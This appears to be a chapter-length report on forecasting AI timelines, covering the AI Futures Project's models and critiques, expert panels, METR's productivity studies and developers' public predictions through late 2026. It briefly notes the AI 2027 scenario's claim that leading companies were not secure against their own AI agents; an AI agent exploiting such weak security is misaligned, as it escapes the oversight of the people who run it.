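| Forecaster | 10% chance by | Median | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
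| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The late ends of these 80% intervals are up to 40 years apart, but the early ends are within five months of one another. For someone deciding how soon protections might be needed, the three forecasters disagreed much less than their medians suggest.

### The first forecast and titotal's critique

The April 2025 forecast had two variants. One extrapolated the time horizon to the level a superhuman coder would need. The other estimated when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and then added time for each gap between those problems and real work. The variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, used its own parameters and got 2032.

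In mid-2025 a forum writer known as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, mainly of the shape of its curve. The forecast gave a 45% chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially even without AI speeding up research. According to titotal, no data supported this, and the particular curve used was arbitrary.

METR's measurements of how capable models are today affect the forecast much less if the modeller assumes shrinking doubling times instead of steady exponential growth. If the first doubling again takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the doubling times add up to 105/0.1, or 1,050 days, so the horizon becomes infinite in under three years wherever it starts. The starting point also matters less for a finite target. If today's horizon were one second instead of 16 hours, reaching 2,000 hours would take four and a half years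 longer under steady exponential growth, but only 13 months longer with the shrinking doubling times.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the argument for faster growth gets stronger as tasks get longer. They thought that going from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, but said that even with no built-in acceleration of this kind, the model gave more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

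The critique also faulted the forecasters for setting the RE-Bench date by judgement instead of using the curve they had fitted to past scores. They had the stronger argument on this point, because the alternative fit would have levelled off at a score of 0.5 when human solutions had already reached 1.0. But they accepted that their RE-Bench dates did not match the time-horizon trend well. They also admitted that a graph they had shared widely did not show a typical run of the model, and they paid titotal a $500 bounty.

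The broadest objection was that a modeller with so few data points and so many free parameters can find a plausible curve for almost any date. Another reader of the exchange said one might as well draw the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that the number of free parameters was a reason to distrust the model, but he defended it as the least bad one available and argued that publishing it let people see and attack the reasoning. That is a fair reason to publish the model, but it does not make the medians of 2027 and 2028 more reliable. The critique is right about the curve, the graph and the thin support from past data. It shows that the model gave little reason to prefer 2027 to 2032, but not that 2027 was too early.

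The two sides also disagreed about how complex the model should be. Lifland wants to include a best guess for every factor that matters, while titotal thought the model was too elaborate for the evidence behind it. A researcher at METR has since published a simplified version of the AI Futures Model.

### Revisions from December 2025 to August 2026

The medians in the table from December 2025 onwards are for the Automated Coder.

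| Published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (AGI) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | First published forecast |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model with less speed-up from AI before full automation |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, better coding agents |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | Uplift and revenue anchors |

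The December model put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its predecessor had. Much of the shift came from a changed assumption about how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. titotal had questioned the earlier treatment of this speed-up, which Lifland had called intuitively reasonable. A 2025 METR trial gave the change some support, finding that experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools.

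The April update relied more on measurements. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that, because of METR's new task suite and results for three new models, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

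Lifland, answering a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog, worked out why his date was later than Kokotajlo's. Replacing Kokotajlo's doubling time with his own moved the date from June to October 2028. Replacing the required horizon of one year with his own figure, 125 years, moved it to December 2029. Their disagreement about what an Automated Coder needs to do therefore added fourteen months, compared with four for their disagreement about a measured trend. The fourteen months understate the size of the larger disagreement, because the model assumes that doublings are getting faster by then. Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings, which would add 31 months at a steady 4.5 months each.

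Another reader objected that the milestone is ambiguous, because no company will ever have to choose between all its engineers and all its AI. The project acknowledged the problem but said every alternative it had considered seemed worse.

The August medians also estimate something slightly different from the earlier ones. Before August, the forecasters had not settled whether they were predicting real dates or the dates that would follow if nobody slowed down. They now assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A delay caused by a government's intervention or a company's decision to postpone a training run would therefore not make the forecast wrong.

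### Why the scenario was set in 2027

When the group began drafting *AI 2027* in January 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. He moved it to 2028 in February 2025, when the draft was almost finished, mainly because of Lifland's modelling. Scott Alexander, a co-author, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the group kept the 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and changing the scenario would have been annoying. He suggested reading the story as an 80th-percentile case for speed. Lifland's own median for AGI was 2031, but the scenario was meant to express Kokotajlo's view, and Lifland thought 2027 plausible enough to put his name to it.

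Because the forecast has a long tail of late dates, its most likely year comes before its median. The way the group wrote the story may have made it faster still. They wrote it one period at a time, and picking the most likely next event each time leaves out most of the delays that, taken together, are quite likely. The group also deliberately included many improbable details. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalls that the group forced itself to choose specific goals for its fictional AI, and thought that choice perhaps 10% or 20% likely.

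Many readers took the title as a prediction. When the December model came out, eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* said that the group had predicted that fully autonomous coding would likely occur by 2027 and was now "backpedaling". The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* correctly described 2027 as the most likely year, but reported a delay of about three years and a new date of 2034 for superintelligence.

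The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) points out that newspaper articles reporting a delay compared the year previously given as most likely with the output of a single model run at median parameters. The parameters were Lifland's, though several articles presented them as Kokotajlo's. The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, since Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The group concedes that it had not displayed its old medians prominently. It added a note about the most likely year to the scenario's website only in November 2025, seven months after publication.

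### How *AI 2027* has compared with events

The AI 2027 scenario is specific enough to check easily. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario's timeline.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
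| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the group put progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It averaged over categories because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times the pace shown on the faulty graph.

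The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while uplift, which is closer to real-world usefulness, was at 17% of the predicted level. The AI Futures Project attributes most of this error to its starting point. It had set the uplift for early 2025 before METR's trial came out, and its later estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of the year. The error is still important, because the feedback from AI to faster research drives the whole scenario.

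By August 2026 the group's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may come from a change in method, since the new grading dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, and SWE-bench had been one of the clearest misses. The group considered the scenario's "Coding Automation" section, which covers early 2026, very accurate. The predictions for mid-2026 were less accurate. The scenario has China merging its AI projects into one national effort, which had not happened, and leading US companies were not secure against their own AI agents. The scenario put Chinese models about six months behind, and the measured gap was about seven.

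The group did this grading itself. At 75% of the scenario's speed, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, assuming the pace stays constant.

### The November 2026 update

In November METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) translated this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%. The December 2025 revision had made the forecast dates later largely by assuming less of this kind of speed-up.

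The whole group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, and puts the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Several simple extrapolations support the 2027 forecast. Extrapolating the recent growth in research taste gives July or September 2027, and extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gives late 2027. Extrapolating self-reported uplift gives a later date, mid-2028.

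The full model gives the earliest date. When the group kept only the simulated histories in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026, the median date was February 2027. This result needs caution because the filter discards nearly all of the model's runs and relies on an unusual few, and the group agrees that the model had gone wrong somewhere. The filter also treats the 1.7-fold figure as known, although METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. Adding a second condition, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, made the predicted date later. The group published quickly because it considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

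The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but thinks the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is somewhat under 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He thinks much of the evidence was available months earlier, in Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements about their own pace. Barring a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to such a researcher existed by the end of 2028.

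## Asking experts, forecasters and company staff

The simulations need numbers that nobody has measured well, such as how much AI already speeds up an engineer, so the forecasters estimate them by judgement. Other researchers use surveys instead of simulations, asking outside experts when AI will reach various milestones. Developers ask their own staff what the newest models can do and how much those models help.

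### From individual answers to one forecast

A good forecasting question has an answer that people can check later, such as "What will be the best score on this test at the end of 2030?" "Will AI transform science?" is too vague to check. Forecasters give a probability when the question is whether something will happen, and percentiles when it asks for a date or quantity. For instance, a 25th percentile of 2039 means the forecaster sees a 25% chance that the event happens by 2039.

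The way a question defines a catastrophe can greatly change the answer. MIT researchers counted anything that cost more than $100 billion, and their panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Another panel was asked about the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population, a definition given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It put the chance of an AI catastrophe by the same year at 0.3%, according to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

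Combining experts' answers by averaging their median dates can produce a year that none of them thinks likely. Suppose one expert's median date for a capability is 2027 and another's is 2037, so the average is 2032. If the two hold the beliefs in this table, and each figure for 2030 to 2034 is spread evenly over the five years, the first expert gives 2032 about a 2% chance and the second about 5%.

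| Arrival | First expert | Second expert | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 56% | 2% | 29% |
| 2028 to 2029 | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| 2030 to 2034 | 10% | 26% | 18% |
| 2035 to 2039 | 2% | 36% | 19% |
| 2040 or later | 2% | 30% | 16% |

Averaging the probabilities, as in the last column, keeps both views and gives a 29% chance that the capability arrives in 2027. Averaging the experts' percentiles instead, by taking the midpoint of their 10th percentiles, then of their 50th, and so on, gives a forecast centred on 2032, with only about a 5% chance for 2027. Although both results come from the same two experts, a company whose protections will be ready in January 2028 would worry about the first and probably not about the second.

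Averaging percentiles makes sense if the experts share a view of how AI progresses and differ mostly through random error. If they have different theories, one of them may be right, and averaging the probabilities is safer.

Researchers can also let experts learn from one another before combining their answers. The MIT team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. It ran three rounds in late 2025. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone eminent. Results also depend on whose forecasts are combined. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that in a tournament for AI forecasting programs, a team of the ten best programs nearly matched professional human forecasters, while a team of all 274 did much worse.

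### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute repeatedly surveys the same people through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. It began the surveys in June 2025 and describes them as monthly, though it had reached only the tenth by August 2026. A typical expert spends 44 minutes on each survey and gives written reasons for their forecasts.

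The institute usually reports the answer of "the median expert", meaning the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. The median expert may be a different person for each question, and those people may disagree widely. The institute's charts also have bands that show how widely the experts' medians are spread. These bands leave out each expert's own uncertainty, so they are not confidence intervals, though readers could easily mistake them for that.

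Murphy and colleagues estimated how much that omission matters. They averaged the experts' distributions and found that uncertainty within individual experts accounted for 49% of the variance in the result, and disagreement between experts for 51%. Two forecasters would produce about the same split if their mean dates were ten years apart and each had a standard deviation of five years, because the variance within each forecast would be 5², or 25, and the variance between the two means would also be 25. A planner who looks only at the range of expert medians therefore misses about half the uncertainty, and would still be uncertain after learning which expert to trust.

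Profession explains little of the disagreement. Computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar forecasts as groups, and superforecasters expected only slightly less progress than the experts.

LEAP's main timeline result comes from a survey in April and May 2026, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the post describes a harder test, beating the best human performance on most such tasks. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the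 experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

The 2050 figure leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050 and a 50% chance only by the late 2050s. These estimates are rough because they come from multiplying one median by another. The forecast is also for when a panel of experts will agree, which could be well after the first such system exists.

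Murphy and colleagues summarise AI company leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, more than twenty years before the panel's median. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are much closer to the leaders' predictions. Some of the gap between the project and the panel may be due to news that came out after the panel answered in the spring, but six months of news can hardly explain most of it.

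### The question about rapid progress

The panel's first report based its contrast between experts and company leaders partly on a question that the institute had misdescribed. The institute had written three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. Experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose the rapid scenario as the closest match in 2030, and the average expert's answer was 23%. The original report described this as a 23% chance that the rapid scenario would be the closest match.

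A forum user, Yarrow Bouchard, spotted the mistake, and titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* worked through its consequences. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 35%. That is the best answer under the institute's scoring rule, even though the expert thinks rapid progress is only 23% likely. The scenario descriptions ran to three and a half pages, so some people probably lost track of the question, and at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

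The institute corrected its report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. It defended the format on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas anyone can count the panel's votes. It also said that other evidence supported its main findings. That defence is fair for the report as a whole, but the correction can't show how each respondent understood the question, so the 23% is weak evidence of how likely experts consider rapid progress. titotal suggested asking experts for their own probability first, then adding a second question that the institute can score.

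### Questions already settled

In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports median expert forecasts of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the score meant five correct answers, and that earlier models had already solved three between them. The jump was therefore smaller than it looked, but the score still came about five years earlier than the median expert had forecast.

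In the spring of 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The longest so far was an hour and a half, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate in March 2025, although METR had published faster rates in January 2026. Before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The experts' longer-term forecast was more cautious. At a seven-month doubling time the horizon would pass eight hours in September 2027, but the experts' median date was 2030.

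The experts also expected AI to progress more slowly in mathematics than it did. They gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040, and a quarter of them put the chance below 30%. In November 2026, thanks to AI, mathematicians had a proof of one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

The proof is only one event, and a test score is very different from AGI. But all three errors are in the same direction, as were those in an earlier tournament described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. This is a reason to move the panel's dates earlier, though the errors don't show by how much. The panellists have also raised their own forecasts. On a ten-point scale of how much a technology changes society, the experts who answered both times raised their average forecast for AI in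 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Anthropic's survey on replacing researchers

A developer's staff use its newest model every day, while outside experts rarely see it. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. The model had reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

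METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk. The lowest answer anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero. That difference matters a great deal to a company when the capability could lead to a catastrophe.

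METR also objected to the framing. The survey's title named the safety level that Anthropic hoped to rule out, and the table with the main question was about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 employees at first gave answers above the lowest option. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they had meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, and it rated the follow-up as a minor issue, but rechecking only the high answers could not correct any that were mistakenly low.

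METR also considered the small sample a minor issue. Sixteen careful probabilities from people who knew the model well would have been more informative than a hundred answers of "below 50%". METR recommended letting people give any percentage, or at least adding an option below 1%. It also recommended neutral wording, more respondents and details of how long each person had used the model. It still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests and the model's months in public use.

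### How well people judge their own speed

METR distrusts such surveys partly because of a trial it ran between February and June 2025. In the trial, described in Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, 16 experienced programmers chose tasks from their own to-do lists, on projects they knew well, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

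Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the abstract of a study in which programmers expected AI to cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%. Afterwards they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but the 246 tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Experts in economics and machine learning also wrongly predicted time savings, of 39% and 38% respectively.

The trial tested early-2025 tools with people working on software they knew very well, so the slowdown is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The gap between participants' impressions and METR's measurements is more likely to persist, though its size may change.

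METR tried to update the result with a larger trial that began in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that AI reduced the returning programmers' times by 18% (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones' by 4% (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because some programmers declined to take part or held back tasks rather than work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held some tasks back, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably added to the reluctance. Some participants ran several AI agents at once while doing something else, and could not say how long any one task had taken.

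METR has tried estimating time savings from records of what the agents did, which avoids the need for people to work without AI. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimated how long a person would have needed for the same work. The model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human estimates. An error that large would obscure the time saved on a single task, but errors in both directions should partly cancel over many tasks.

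### Speed and value

Even an accurate estimate of how much AI speeds up a task can overstate how much it helps. A researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but without AI the researcher would not have built it, because it wasn't worth two days of work.

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI increased their speed and, separately, the value of what they produced. The median estimate for speed was a factor of 3, while the medians for value ranged from 1.4 to 2 across three differently worded questions. On one of the value questions, respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The March 2025 estimate covers the period of METR's first trial, in which programmers were slower with AI, although they did different work from the survey respondents.

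METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, though they may have corrected, or overcorrected, for the known bias. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed cold took part, so the sample may also lean towards enthusiasts. METR advises AI companies to ask about value, and to ask managers or productivity researchers, who may judge the gains more soberly than the people doing the work.

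### The October polls

The largest figures come from inside Anthropic. In October 2026, users of its most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The estimates came from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's messaging system. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR called the poll answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and because one person's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

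If staff always exaggerated by the same factor, the growth in their answers would still be informative. But Anthropic's surveys are hard to compare over time. Those for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos Preview was a Slack poll of 130 people. The choice between median and mean also matters when a few people give very high answers. In one earlier survey of heavy users, the median gain was 2 but the mean was over 3, according to *wunan's Shortform*.

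A calculation by Kwa, a METR researcher, helps show how large gains for each person could fit with METR's estimate that Anthropic's overall pace had roughly doubled. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helps with nothing else, then under a standard economic model AI multiplies research output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, because AI probably helps less with the most important code. The estimate would be lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same job, or if people now write code that hardly matters.

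Research also depends on computing power, so Kwa uses a rule from researcher Ryan Greenblatt. If computing power stays the same, the company's pace rises with researchers' output to the power 0.55. Under this rule, when researchers produce 2.8 times as much, the company moves 1.8 times as fast.

The same rule gives different results for the October polls depending on what the staff meant. If they were 12 times as productive only at coding, their research output rose by 12^0.5, or about 3.5, and the company's pace doubled, much as METR found. If they meant all of their research, the pace should have nearly quadrupled. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that AI is speeding up the company's research but gave no figure, saying "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

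## How developers state their estimates

Outsiders usually learn a developer's estimate from a remark by its chief executive or a line in a policy paper. The estimate may be a single date, a range of dates, a probability, or only a word such as "plausible", and the form affects whether anyone can later tell if the developer was right.

### Dates, windows, probabilities and hedges

Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, often states his estimates as dates. In March 2024 he wrote that AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human "next year". The estimate is easy to remember and has a deadline, but "probably" could mean 55% or 95%, and people disagree about what would count as smarter.

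In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, but it gave no probability for that window. Anthropic could have meant a 90% interval, which would make the forecast remarkably confident, or only the most likely half-year, in which case it could have put the probability well below 50%.

Developers give probabilities less often. In October 2025 Musk put the chance that xAI's Grok 5 would amount to AGI at 10%. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has for years given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. At the end of 2011 he described his forecast as a lognormal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a mode of 2025. Those two dates imply a σ of about 0.37, a median of about 2027 and an 80% interval of roughly 2021 to 2036.

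As a company, Google DeepMind has been vaguer. In its April 2025 paper on AGI safety, it said that it was highly uncertain about timing but found it "plausible" that powerful AI systems would exist by 2030. No outcome could prove that wrong. It was still enough to support the paper's argument that safety measures should be ones the company can put in place quickly whenever they become necessary. An estimate like this gives a planner reason to prepare, but it doesn't help them choose between a security upgrade that takes six months and a better one that takes three years.

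The dates given in some of these statements have now arrived. The table also includes a prediction Amodei made at the Council on Foreign Relations and one OpenAI published in a short policy statement.

| Made | Prediction | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Musk: AI smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed. Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the end of 2025, had a 50% time horizon of under five hours |
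| March 2025 | Amodei: AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for the industry. Amodei said in October 2025 that it was true inside Anthropic and at some other companies |
| March 2025 | Anthropic: powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | The window is still open |
| October 2025 | OpenAI: an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 | OpenAI declared the goal met on 6 September |
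| October 2025 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |
| November 2025 | OpenAI: AI able to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Far exceeded. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November |

Companies sometimes underestimate how soon capabilities will arrive, as the last row shows. OpenAI expected more significant discoveries in 2028 and beyond, but they came about two years early.

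### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced the two research dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025. It is unclear whether they were making a forecast. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* quotes Altman as saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have the two systems on time. In TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he calls the March 2028 date "our goal". The Information reported a "very specific prediction" from Pachocki, and Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, wrote that the company was "tracking toward" both dates.

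A prediction normally implies better than even odds, but something can be plausible at 20%, and a company may aim for something even less likely. Altman's post about the dates is probably the best guide to how to read them. He called them internal goals and added, "We may totally fail at this goal." September 2026 was a target, and OpenAI never said how likely it was to meet it.

OpenAI could also influence the result. Engadget reported that Altman called the two objectives the "core thrust of our research program". Meeting the date would therefore show that the company can carry out its plans, without showing that it can forecast.

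OpenAI's definition of an AI research intern became more precise over time. In October 2025, The Decoder reported Pachocki's description of a system with a research intern's capabilities that would significantly speed up human research, but the description included no task length or test. By March 2026 OpenAI had added a task length. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described an "autonomous AI research intern" that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. On 6 September OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached the goal. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

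The task length had been public for almost six months, so OpenAI did not invent it at the last minute. But OpenAI had replaced "autonomous" with "under human direction" and now described the tasks as "well-defined". Both changes make the goal easier to meet, though they fit the word "intern", since real interns also get clear assignments and supervision.

The most quoted evidence is that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A workday here is eight hours, so agents ran for about 25 hours for every eight hours that a person worked. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The figure measures running time, though Jungco (2026) observes in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that it may sound like three additional researchers. An agent that spends eight hours failing adds as much to the total as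 one that succeeds, and a researcher who starts four agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer adds four agents' worth of time for one result.

OpenAI published other signs of heavy use. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, although the company's computing power had also grown. Fewer people were asking for help in one of the main internal support channels, and one team had stopped holding its help sessions because agents could now solve many of the problems. These figures are strong evidence that the agents were useful, but they don't show that an agent could do a few days' research.

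OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January and had grown since. Agents were also doing much more technical support and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of their output. OpenAI said that people still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. This division of work fits the word "intern" and is the clearest sign of how far the company was from its 2028 goal.

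The most relevant evidence is how often agents finished the tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain results. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's October success rates allow a rough estimate for longer tasks. Success fell from 46% on tasks of two to four hours to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, which corresponds to a β of about 0.66 on METR's logistic curve. If success kept falling along the same curve, agents would complete about one in six tasks that take a person three working days. The true rate could be quite different, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate and probably choose differently for long ones.

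The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so it is unclear whether one in six is good enough. A system that "can carry out" tasks of a few days might succeed nearly always or only occasionally. METR reports a time horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra, which supports OpenAI's verdict for tidy tasks that a program can grade. For the messier work inside OpenAI, the verdict holds only if "can carry out" includes occasional success.

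Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the company had missed the goal. Gear Live (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had met the goal "according to its own metrics". OpenAI called its measurements preliminary, explained its methods, and warned that the overall pace of research would probably lag behind the individual figures. This openness makes the announcement more useful, but a company that has publicly announced a date still has an obvious reason to conclude that it met it.

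OpenAI could still avoid the same difficulty in March 2028 by choosing a set of research tasks now, stating the success rate it will require and the amount of human help it will allow, and asking an outside evaluator to run the test. The goal is currently loosely defined. In October 2025 The Decoder described it as a fully autonomous AI researcher capable of running independent research projects. In September 2026 OpenAI wrote of an automated researcher "that can work under human supervision". A system could meet the later description and still fall well short of the earlier one.

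### Anthropic's window for "powerful AI"

Anthropic made its prediction in its recommendations to the White House for a national AI plan. The company defined powerful AI by four properties. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. It could use every interface available to a person doing digital work. It could reason through complex tasks on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a very able employee would. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

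Anthropic attributed the prediction to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but the essay said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and that it might take much longer. The document presented this early possible date as the one the company expected.

In November 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule for converting research output into pace appeared earlier, published a critique of Anthropic's prediction. He gave Anthropic credit for making one at all, since other companies had no official date for anything comparable. But using his own, more testable version of the definition, he gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true by early 2027. He also wanted Anthropic to say what it expected to happen along the way. A company that expects Nobel-level AI in eighteen months must expect something striking in six, and if it says what that is, outsiders can start checking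 before the deadline.

Amodei's prediction about code comes closest to such a milestone, and it shows why the wording has to be exact. "90% of code" could mean code worldwide or only at Anthropic, and it could count every line an AI typed or only those that no person rewrote. By October 2025, the prediction was false on the broadest reading and, according to Amodei, true on a much narrower one.

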